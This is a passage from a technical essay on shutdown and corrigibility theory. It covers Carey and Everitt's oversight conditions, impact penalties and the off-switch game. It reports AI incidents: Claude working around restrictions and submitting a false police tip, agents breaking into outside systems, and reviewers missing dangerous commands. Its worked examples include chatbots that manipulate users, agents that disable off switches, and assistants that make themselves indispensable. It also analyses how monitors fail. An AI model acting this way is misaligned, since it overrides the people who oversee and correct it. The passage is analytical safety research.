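In Carey and Everitt's model, the overseer's request comes before the assistant's second decision, so a request can always prevent what follows. Here nobody could have made a request about the form before the model sent it. Staff could have stopped only the whole testing process in time, and whether they should have depends on what that process was worth on average, given what they knew. One false tip that did no lasting damage doesn't settle that. Anthropic says the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact,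 so the harm term in the loss formula was small. But a spam label, not Anthropic's monitoring, kept it small in this case.

Most of the reported incidents were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An overseer who approves a task because she expects a restriction to limit it may therefore have misjudged what the assistant will do.

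Searching the records afterwards is also difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Such a search can show how often an overseer has missed something, but it cannot undo what the AI did.

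After the October review, Anthropic turned off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. An overseer who can't trust what she sees can take the same precaution, but she gives up whatever she would have learned from the tests.

### The objection that the overseer is idealised

Even if the proof is valid, one can object that it assumes the ability that is hardest for an overseer to have. The theorem requires her to recognise every case in which the assistant's work would leave her worse off than stopping, but people use capable assistants for work they cannot easily do or check themselves. If she could reliably recognise those cases, much of the original safety problem would already be solved.

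The difficulty remains even if the assistant is better designed. In slides from January 2026, Nayebi notes that his assistant's best policy is corrigible whatever the human does, but that the human is sure to benefit only if she is vigilant.

Carey and Everitt accept part of the objection. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement, and they leave open how much less would be safe enough in practice. Under the loss formula, an overseer is good enough for a particular use of an assistant if the harm from her missed shutdowns is smaller than the benefit of the assistant's useful work. An ordinary overseer might meet that standard for routine work with limited harm, such as the original server example. The objection remains serious where the harm from one missed shutdown could outweigh the value of all the other work, or where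 nobody knows how large the harm could be.

### AI advisers and debate

One reply is to give the overseer better advice. Carey and Everitt mention AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan in front of her. The hope is that flaws are easier to point out than to hide, so an overseer who could not have found a flaw alone may recognise it once an adviser points it out. Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the evidence is mixed, since researchers have found that weak models judge stronger ones effectively in some settings but not in others.

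An adviser helps only if it catches cases that the overseer would miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those. Together they would have missed 110 commands, or 10.4 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the reviewer alone. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands overall but about 5 per cent of those the reviewer had missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. To make the example with the customer records safe, an overseer and her advisers would together have to miss fewer than 2.3 per cent of the disasters.

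The reviewer's mistakes also show that the overseer's knowledge of what she wants is the hardest part of her knowledge to replace. An adviser can know the consequences of an action better than she does and still be wrong about whether she wants it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of them and wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

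### Assistants that explain their plans

Carey and Everitt also suggest training the assistant to explain the consequences of its plans. Some evidence suggests that people examine plans more closely than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of its permission prompts. But a user may reject a plan because she would prefer a different one, so the higher rate doesn't show that reviewing plans helps users catch more of the dangerous ones.

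In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how explanation affects accuracy. They built an interface that listed what the task required, what the agent had assumed and where the evidence for each point was. Twelve new participants judged finished work with this interface and with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. They judged 77 per cent of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73 per cent with the ordinary record, a difference too small to count as an improvement in a study of this size. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 compared with 3.6.

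Part of the reason may be that the explanations repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote them from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. To support vigilance, an explanation has to describe what the assistant will actually do, including anything it does after the overseer approves. It also has to make her more likely to stop bad plans, not just more comfortable with her decisions. Carey and Everitt suggest guarding against false explanations with training methods that remove the incentive to lie and tools that look inside the assistant for signs of lying.

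### Stopping by default when unsure

Since vigilance permits any number of unnecessary stops, the overseer could stop the assistant whenever she has doubts, but she has to notice that she is unsure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, rejecting any code that participants rated at 3 or lower for confidence would have caught only 9 of the 43 defects they missed. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

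Overman and Bayati replace the feeling of doubt with a calculation. In their method, several overseers, which can be small AI models or simple tests, score each action the assistant might take. They also score a conservative alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the alternative. The assistant takes the action with the highest value of

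U − λΔ,

where U is here the assistant's own score for the action, and λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts. After each action, the method observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the average loss that the user will tolerate and η is the step size.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a step without loss lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen safe steps undo the effect of one full loss. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss then stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their tests on programming problems, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave, and the rate of bad outcomes closely matched the target.

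This method could replace a vigilant overseer only if three things are true. First, the conservative alternative has to be safe, which is close to Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. Second, somebody has to observe the loss after each step, but Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false police tip. Third, the target has to reflect how bad the losses are. If wiping the customer records counts as a loss of 1, the benefit of 2.3 per update corresponds to a target of about 0.00002. The method also adjusts only after a loss, so it won't prevent the first disaster unless it starts out conservative enough.

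People can also set rules, before the assistant begins, for when it must stop. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that an overseer who reviews every action loses the advantage of having an agent, while one who reviews only broad patterns sees some harms too late. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of a research leader's messages an hour. They propose that she set its limits and specify when it must hand a decision back to her, then inspect the results and revise the rules. Such rules would produce vigilance only if they triggered a stop in every bad case.

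Anthropic had given rules of this kind to the model that sent the police tip. The model was not allowed to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything or send anything destructive. But The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of bans covers only the harms its writers thought of. A rule that the model must stop before doing anything outside a list of permitted actions would have covered the form, unless the list included form submissions, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

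## What the world is worth after shutdown

An overseer who stops the assistant gets whatever shutdown is worth at that moment. Obedience and vigilance together guarantee that she does at least that well on average, which Carey and Everitt call weakly outperforming shutdown. But neither condition prevents the value of shutdown from falling.

In the server example, shutdown was worth 0, and a vigilant overseer gained 2.3 by shutting the assistant down only if the report contained failures. Suppose the assistant has already committed the company to a contract that costs it 3 whether or not the update goes ahead. Shutdown is now worth −3, and running the assistant is worth +1, −2 or −23, depending on the report. The overseer should make the same choices as before, and she still gains 2.3 over shutdown. Her total is −3 + 2.3 = −0.7, which is below the acceptable level even though she made no mistake.

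### How an assistant becomes indispensable

The contract makes every option worse by the same amount. An assistant can also make only shutdown worse, as it did earlier by making the company dependent on it. Suppose the assistant has let the staff's instructions for running the servers by hand go out of date. Running the assistant is still worth +4, +1 or −20, but shutting it down now leaves the company with servers that nobody can manage.

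| Value of shutdown | Vigilant overseer's choice after failures | Average for the human | Gain over shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| −5 | Stop | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| −10 | Stop | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| −18 | Stop | −1.3 | 16.7 |
| −30 | Let it run | −1.7 | 28.3 |

As shutdown gets worse, the human's average falls but her gain over shutdown rises. Managers who judged the assistant by how much they would lose without it would rate it highest in the last row, where they are worst off.

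The caution condition rules out every row except the first. That is stricter than necessary here, because the human still benefits when shutdown is worth −5 or −10. But she benefits only because the assistant's work happens to be valuable enough, which a general theorem can't assume.

The assistant does not have to intend any of this. The caution condition concerns only what shutdown is worth, so it also fails if the staff lose their skills because the assistant has done the job well for years.

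### Before or after the assistant acts

Carey and Everitt measure the value of shutdown after the assistant's first decision has had its effects, while Nayebi measures it before the assistant has done anything. Let S be the true situation at the start, drawn from the prior P₀, and let u_o(S) be what the human gets in that situation if the assistant's action does not go ahead. Nayebi requires the average of u_o(S) under P₀ to be at least zero.

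The two versions agree in a one-round game but can disagree when the assistant acts first. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 at the start because the staff can run the servers by hand. The assistant's first decision then makes their instructions useless in 40 per cent of cases, lowering the value of shutdown in those cases to −15. Nayebi's condition still holds, but Carey and Everitt's fails because shutdown is now worth 0.4 × (−15) = −6 on average.

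Nayebi's condition can also fail when Carey and Everitt's holds. If the servers are in such bad shape that leaving them alone is worth −2, Nayebi's condition fails at the outset. But an assistant that starts by repairing them and writing instructions for the staff could raise the value of shutdown to +1, which satisfies Carey and Everitt's condition.

Nayebi's benefit theorem assumes that the game satisfies caution "by design". But the value of shutdown at the start depends on where people use the assistant, so choosing good goals for the assistant can't make that value acceptable. Somebody has to check it, though one check is enough for a single round. For example, before the assistant takes over the servers, they could make sure that the staff can run them.

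In Nayebi's game of many rounds, the caution condition still covers only the starting situation. By the tenth round, the assistant may have changed the servers nine times, and if the human says no, she gets whatever shutdown is worth at that point. The theorem for this game therefore adds a separate assumption that the human's expected utility is never below zero as long as the assistant has waited for approval, told the truth and avoided irreversible steps. Nayebi calls this vigilance, but the human can't guarantee it just by paying attention. If running is worth −20 and shutdown −30, she ends up below zero whichever answer she gives. The vigilance assumption therefore also has to cover the value of shutdown in later rounds, which the caution condition leaves out.

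Nayebi also offers an optional correction for late shutdowns, which multiplies the value of a shutdown by 1 − L, where L measures how far humans have lost control on a scale from 0 to 1. At L = 0.75, the correction lowers a value of 4 to 1 and raises a value of −4 to −1. Because it can never turn a positive value negative, it can't represent an assistant that has made its own removal harmful.

Carey and Everitt's version does account for such an assistant, but it doesn't forbid dependence. Suppose the assistant's first decision earns the company 20 and creates a dependence that would cost 15 on shutdown. Shutdown would still leave the company 5 better off than if it had never had the assistant, so the assistant passes, even though stopping it has become expensive.

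### What counts as shutdown

The value of shutdown also depends on what "off" means. Carey and Everitt mention that directly switching off a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and may achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind a simple off switch: people can identify the dangerous activity in time, the activity is confined to parts they can reach, and interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. The second assumption can fail when a system has delegated its work, and the third can fail when it runs an electricity network.

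Engineers and lawmakers dealt with similar problems long before AI. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares AI agents with three older kinds of machine. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and it is generally safe to do so. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects the others, so operators must coordinate the stop across the network.

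An AI agent can be harder to stop than any of these, because several companies may each control a part of it. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face blocked the attack but did not know who was behind it. It took another four days for OpenAI to discover that the agents were its own. In the meantime, Hugging Face could keep the agents out but could not shut them down.

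Shutdown is also worth less if the only available stop halts a lot of harmless work, and a vigilant overseer then has to tolerate more harm before using it. For example, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July.

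The EU's AI Act requires that people can bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not specify what a safe state is or who may order the halt. He surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

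The formal models also simplify what happens after shutdown. In Nayebi's game of many rounds, the situation then stops changing, so every later round is worth the same to the human. An electricity network keeps changing after its controller shuts down, and an hour without control may do little harm while a day does a great deal.

### Stopping halfway through a task

A shutdown request often arrives while the assistant is in the middle of a task. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where she takes control of the task. In both cases, designers must decide whether the agent should stop at once or finish its current step, and how to undo what it has already done.

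Suppose an assistant is halfway through moving customer records to a new database. Halting immediately leaves the records split between two places, an outcome worth −6. An orderly shutdown, in which the assistant finishes the batch and checks it, is worth 0 if the assistant is working properly. If the assistant is corrupting the records, finishing the batch is worth −30. The orderly shutdown is better only if the chance of a fault is below 20 per cent. But the overseer may be asking for shutdown because she suspects a fault, so the chance could be much higher than usual.

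For this reason, it helps if an orderly shutdown does not rely on the assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graduated controls that operate outside the agent's own reasoning and can slow, pause, isolate or completely end the agent. It also makes whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. In the customer records example, the company could keep a copy of the old database and restore it after an immediate halt, which would bring the value of that halt close to 0 whether or not the assistant was faulty.

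Handing back control also requires knowing who should receive it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent stopped when asked, but the shutdown left the real owner worse off.

### Penalising large or irreversible effects

A designer cannot check caution directly without knowing what the human values. Carey and Everitt suggest instead giving the assistant a reason to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, which does not require that knowledge. Their main example is *attainable utility preservation*, a method from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

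The designer gives the agent its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score that the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a in situation s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty for an action is the total change in these scores compared with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

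The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the reward for the main task and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The scale is usually the sum of the scores after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals do not matter.

Suppose the server assistant can install an update over the old system or alongside it. Overwriting is slightly faster, so it earns a reward of 1 instead of 0.9. The three auxiliary goals are to run the old billing program, restore last week's data and serve web pages.

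| Action | Billing | Restoring | Web pages | Penalty ÷ scale | Reward − penalty at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overwrite | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18/30 = 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Install alongside | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3/30 = 0.1 | 0.85 |

The assistant installs the update alongside the old system without anyone having to tell it that the company values its old billing program. If λ were below 0.2, it would overwrite the old system.

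The method works because many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs it, probably including the human's actual goal. Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and five goals were enough. If the goals had been unrelated, the agent would have needed an enormous number of them before one happened to protect the right things. An assistant that preserves many possibilities is therefore likely to leave an acceptable world when it stops, provided the world was acceptable to begin with and doing nothing is safe.

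The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, which affects whether the agent allows shutdown. In one test, the agent would be shut off after two steps unless it disabled its off switch. Disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent could achieve, because it can't pursue any auxiliary goal once it is off. The full method penalised this increase, and the agent left the switch alone. When only losses were penalised, the agent disabled the switch.

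A simpler variant that looked only one step ahead also disabled the off switch. It compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it, so the two options seemed almost equivalent. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, that comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250 at the discount rate used in the tests. The full method passed all five tests, including the one with the off switch, while an ordinary learning agent passed two.

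### Where the penalty falls short of caution

Attainable utility preservation protects what the agent could still achieve, while caution concerns what the human has left once the agent is off. Suppose the assistant encrypts the company's files and keeps the only key. It can still read and restore everything, so its scores on the auxiliary goals barely change and the penalty is close to zero. But the company loses its files if it shuts the assistant down, so the assistant has made itself indispensable. Nayebi's version of the penalty instead measures features of the world, such as whether the off switch works. A designer could add whether the staff can read the files, but would have to think of that feature first.

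The penalty also treats good and bad effects alike. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A designer can fix this by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect which effects matter, but that brings back the problem of specifying human values. Because the penalty applies to good effects too, it can discourage an assistant from writing the instructions that would make its own shutdown safer.

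Another difficulty is deciding which effects the agent should undo. If the penalty compares the world with how it would have been had the agent never acted, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put the vase back on the belt afterwards to reduce the difference. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But then an agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it again, even if the wind will knock over a vase inside. Lindner and colleagues also examine a proposal to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, and point out that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown.

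Designers also have to choose λ. If it is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty fails to prevent harm. Designers often start high and reduce λ until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Overman and Bayati's method avoids this guesswork but assumes that the default action is safe.

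That assumption fails where doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where the car will probably crash if the agent stops acting. The electricity network has the same problem. Suppose the auxiliary scores total 30 if the assistant keeps the power on and 5 after a blackout. The penalty for keeping the power on is then (30 − 5) / 5 = 5. With a reward of 1 and λ = 0.5, keeping the power on scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, while doing nothing scores 0, so the assistant lets the power fail. Raising λ only widens the difference. The designers would first have to provide a safe default, such as handing the network to human operators who are ready to run it.

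## Shutting down without being asked, and control when values change

A harmless shutdown protects the human only if something triggers it. In the benefit theorem, the trigger is the overseer's request, but the experiments with testers and programmers suggest that people often fail to make one. Carey and Everitt add that an assistant that relies on requests needs constant supervision, which may be impractical. They therefore examine how the human could benefit from an assistant that works out for itself when to shut down.

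### An assistant that judges for itself

An assistant is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not anybody asks. Formally, for every o that can occur,

E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o] implies P(S = 0 | o) = 1.

The left-hand side is the same as in the definition of vigilance, but the right-hand side now concerns what the assistant does instead of what the overseer asks. An aligned assistant may also shut down when it doesn't need to. Carey and Everitt expect a real aligned assistant to infer people's preferences from earlier interactions or other data.

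The definition has a simpler form. If the assistant is certain to shut down after o, the human gets exactly the value of shutdown, so she can't be doing worse than that. An assistant is therefore aligned if and only if

E[U | o] ≥ E[U₀ | o] for every o that can occur.

Proposition 8, that every cautious and shutdown aligned policy is beneficial, follows almost immediately. Averaging both sides over all observations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution gives E[U₀] ≥ 0. Carey and Everitt prove this by reusing their proof for shutdown instructable policies. The first step of that proof was to show that the assistant is always off after a bad observation, which is now true by definition.

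The same opening step proves Proposition 9, that every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but not every shutdown aligned policy is shutdown instructable. An aligned assistant leaves no bad observations, so the overseer has nothing to miss and counts as vigilant even if she isn't watching. If a cautious, aligned assistant is not shutdown instructable, the only possible reason is that it is not obedient.

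In the server example, suppose the overseer is asleep and the assistant reads the test reports itself. If it cancels the update after every report with failures, the company gets 2.3 on average, as much as it would with an overseer who stopped only those updates. If it misreads half of those reports and installs the update anyway, the average falls to 2.3 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.3. That is still more than the 0 from shutdown, so the assistant counts as aligned. Now suppose the overseer wakes up and reads the reports, while the assistant behaves as before. After a report with failures, she expects an average of 0.5 × (−20) = −10, which is less than 0, so the assistant no longer counts as aligned. Whether the assistant meets the definition depends on what the overseer knows, and the definition is easier to meet when she knows less.

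An aligned assistant also has to find out what the human wants. A vigilant overseer already has some idea of what she wants, but she has to understand the assistant's plans. Nayebi criticises Carey and Everitt's framework for assuming access to an explicit baseline of human utility, which limits its practical use. This criticism is more serious for an assistant that must apply such a baseline without help.

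### When doubt forces the assistant to obey

An aligned assistant does not have to listen to anyone, but in some circumstances it can stay aligned only by doing what a vigilant overseer asks. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 gives four assumptions under which this happens:

1. The assistant does not always shut down.
2. Its second decision settles whether it is off.
3. It is uncertain about the human's values. If the overseer has asked for shutdown, or may have failed to ask when she should, then shutdown might really be the better option for all the assistant can tell.
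4. It is cautious.

An aligned assistant that meets these assumptions must be *weakly* shutdown instructable, which means it is cautious, ensures vigilance and obeys every request the overseer actually makes.

Suppose a user asks the chatbot to stop, and the chatbot is 99.9 per cent sure that she is enjoying the conversation and typed the request by mistake. Continuing is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998 on average, so a chatbot that maximised her expected utility would carry on. But a few of the users who give this impression do want to stop and know it, and an aligned chatbot must, by definition, be off with certainty for each of them. Since it cannot tell them from the others, it has to stop for everyone who makes the request.

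The argument works because the definition does not allow even a small chance of error. It stops working once the assistant knows exactly what the user wants, because the assistant can then ignore her request and remain aligned.

Carey and Everitt's formula for the third assumption is stronger than their description of it in words. Under the formula, if the overseer ever asks for shutdown, it must be possible that shutdown is the better option after *anything* the assistant might see, including a clear request to continue from a vigilant overseer. An aligned assistant could then never continue, which contradicts the first assumption. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only overseers who never ask for shutdown. The argument about the chatbot needs a weaker version of the assumption, applied separately to each thing the assistant might see and comparing shutdown with actually running.

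### Two chatbots with the same results

Carey and Everitt's own chatbot shows what an aligned assistant can do when it has no such doubt. As before, half of its users like the conversation, and manipulation reverses a user's request. In their formulas, her utility is

U = S × (2L − 1),

where L is 1 if she likes the conversation and 0 if she dislikes it.

| Chatbot's policy | User's taste | Her request | What the chatbot does | Her utility |
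|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Likes it | Continue | Continues | +1 |
| Respect and obey | Dislikes it | Stop | Stops | 0 |
| Manipulate and invert | Likes it | Stop | Continues | +1 |
| Manipulate and invert | Dislikes it | Continue | Stops | 0 |

Each kind of user gets the same utility from both policies, and the average is ½ under each. Both policies are shutdown aligned, because the chatbot is always off for users who dislike the conversation. Under the manipulative policy, the chatbot can still work out each user's taste from her reversed request.

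Carey and Everitt then change the user's values so that she cares only about the chatbot doing as she asks. She still makes her requests in the same way. Their figures fit a utility of +1 when the chatbot does as she asks and −1 when it doesn't. The manipulative chatbot never does, so she always gets −1. If somebody forced it to shut down, the half of users who had asked it to stop would get +1 and the rest −1, an average of 0. The manipulative chatbot is now worse for her than shutdown, while the respectful one is worth +1.

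The policy can fail even if nobody values obedience for its own sake. If tastes stay as they were but users learn to see through the manipulation, each user asks for what she wants and the chatbot still does the opposite. It continues for those who dislike the conversation, who get −1, and stops for those who like it, who get 0, so the average is −½. The original result depended on the manipulation working exactly as the chatbot expected, and users had no way to correct the chatbot if the manipulation failed.

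### Non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt suggest that a simple test of whether the human is in control is whether the assistant would still obey her if she changed her mind. They trace the idea to Alexander Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*. In 2020 he named the property *non-obstruction* and proposed it as an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

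To make this precise, Carey and Everitt take a list of possible changes in the human. Each change consists of a new utility function and a new way of making requests, while the assistant's policy stays the same. The policy is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list,

E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

The human must do at least as well, by her new values, as she would if somebody forced the assistant off. The manipulative chatbot fails this test for both changes described above. More generally, shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction (Proposition 15).

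No assistant could be non-obstructive for every change in values, because the overseer might acquire new values and stop paying attention at the same time. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that *preserve vigilance*, meaning that wherever the overseer was vigilant before the change, she still is afterwards. By Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all such changes.

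One direction of the proof reuses the benefit theorem. Suppose the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance. The change preserves vigilance by assumption. It can't affect obedience, because obedience is defined by setting the request to "shut down" by intervention, regardless of the overseer's habits, and her utility comes after shutdown in the chain of events. Both conditions therefore still hold, so the first four lines of the earlier proof give E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

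This step needs the strict form of obedience. The chatbot in the earlier example obeys every request it gets, but only because the users it would ignore, those who like the conversation, never ask it to stop. If they all had to leave for work and asked it to stop, it would ignore them. If continuing were worth −10 to each of them, the average value over all users would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.

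The other direction starts from a fault and constructs values that make the fault ruinous. There are two cases.

If the overseer is not fully vigilant, she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown after a bad observation, and the assistant sometimes keeps running. Suppose her utility changes only in that running after a bad observation lowers it by a large amount α. The same observations are bad, so she is vigilant exactly where she was before, and the value of shutdown hasn't changed. But her average utility now falls without limit as α grows.

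If the assistant is not obedient, then after some observation it might stay on even if the human asked it to stop. We can change her behaviour so that she does ask at that point, and change her utility so that she loses α if the assistant ignores her. Asking for shutdown more often never makes an overseer less vigilant, so this change also preserves vigilance, and again the loss has no limit.

In the server example, suppose an overseer catches every report with failures, except that she lapses in one update in a million. Her average is then 2.3 − α/1,000,000, which is negative once α exceeds 2.3 million. If she lapses less often, a larger α still makes the average negative. Carey and Everitt use this reasoning to justify conditions that require certainty.

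The theorem does not address caution. Non-obstruction compares leaving the assistant on with shutting it down after it has acted, so an assistant that has made itself indispensable can pass. A comparison with a world in which the assistant was never switched on would expose this problem.

The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance also excludes some ordinary cases. Carey and Everitt mention a person who originally preferred the assistant to keep running, so she was vigilant without having to notice anything. If her preferences change, she has to start noticing, and the theorem applies only if she succeeds. The same is true of the sleeping overseer, whose aligned assistant did nothing she needed to notice. Relying on such an assistant gives her no practice in the supervision she would need if her values changed.

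### Whether the worst case asks too much

A critic can object that the proof fixes the assistant first and then chooses human values that make its flaw as harmful as necessary. Perhaps nobody will ever hold those values. The resulting test also doesn't separate good assistants from bad ones, since an assistant that ignores one request in a million fails it, as does one that ignores every request.

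If a person's losses are limited, certainty is no longer necessary. Suppose the company could lose at most 1,000 from any failed update. Lapses with a total probability of p then add at most 1,000p to its expected loss, and the company still benefits as long as p is no greater than 0.0023. Since a fifth of updates produce reports with failures, the overseer could miss about one such report in 87, which is a demanding standard but not an impossible one. The limit is hard to justify, however, because it has to hold for whatever the company comes to care about later as well as for what it cares about now.

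For that reason, the strict conditions make most sense for an assistant whose designers cannot foresee who will use it or for what. Carey and Everitt add that shutdown instructability could help with non-obstruction even if designers had the human's utility function and could build an assistant to maximise it. If the human later changes her mind, her next request can reflect a change that the utility function written down earlier does not include.

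Thorstad would narrow the demand in another way. He argues that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, and asks only that an agent accept shutdown where its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. A chatbot that ignores a shutdown request from a user who is late for work would meet this standard. But an assistant that used this freedom would have to recognise which cases are harmless, so safety would again depend on the assistant's own judgement in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

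An assistant that has always obeyed might still disobey a new kind of request, and a proof by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) suggests that this is likely. They assumed that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, then in a new situation, for every set of rewards that favours shutdown, one can construct others that favour staying on. With enough of these alternatives, the chance that the agent favours shutdown becomes very small.

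Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, because it has learned something about theft and not just about particular snakes. In the same way, an agent used to honouring shutdown requests will probably honour an unfamiliar one. He accepts that behaviour in new situations is imperfect and that more experience of shutdown requests in training could improve safety. His argument is a good reason to think hidden disobedience is less common than Krakovna and Kramár's model implies. It doesn't answer Theorem 14, where any probability above zero is enough.

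Strictness can also reduce performance. Thorstad warns of a "safety tax", the performance that designers give up to prevent resistance to shutdown. His example is a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one small game, the agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent trained perfectly by this method chooses each length half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad can make the loss as large as he likes by adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game.

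Like the converse of Theorem 14, this argument raises the stakes until a small flaw becomes unacceptable, so a critic who dismisses one for relying on extreme cases should be wary of the other. The performance loss in Thorstad's example also comes from indifference to running time, which obedience does not require. An obedient assistant can run for as long as its work is useful, and it loses performance only when somebody tells it to stop.

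## Deference that comes from uncertainty about what the human wants

Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience requires an assistant to shut down on request but gives it no reason to. One line of research tries to supply one. Suppose the assistant aims only to give the human what she wants but is unsure what that is. If she tries to stop it, that is evidence that it has misjudged her, so stopping serves its own aim. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*.

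### The game and its theorem

An assistant is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability for each value U might take. The assistant moves first. It can (1) act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, (2) switch itself off, or (3) tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either switch it off or let it act. The assistant's score always equals the value the human gets.

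| Assistant's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human, in this model, lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting for her therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than either of their averages:

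E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The difference of 0.4 is the expected loss she prevents. If the assistant were 99 per cent sure the action was good, acting would be worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99, so it would still wait, but the advantage would be only 0.01.

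The result depends on her answer being related to U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, decided whether the assistant went off, the value of waiting would lie between the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the higher of the two.

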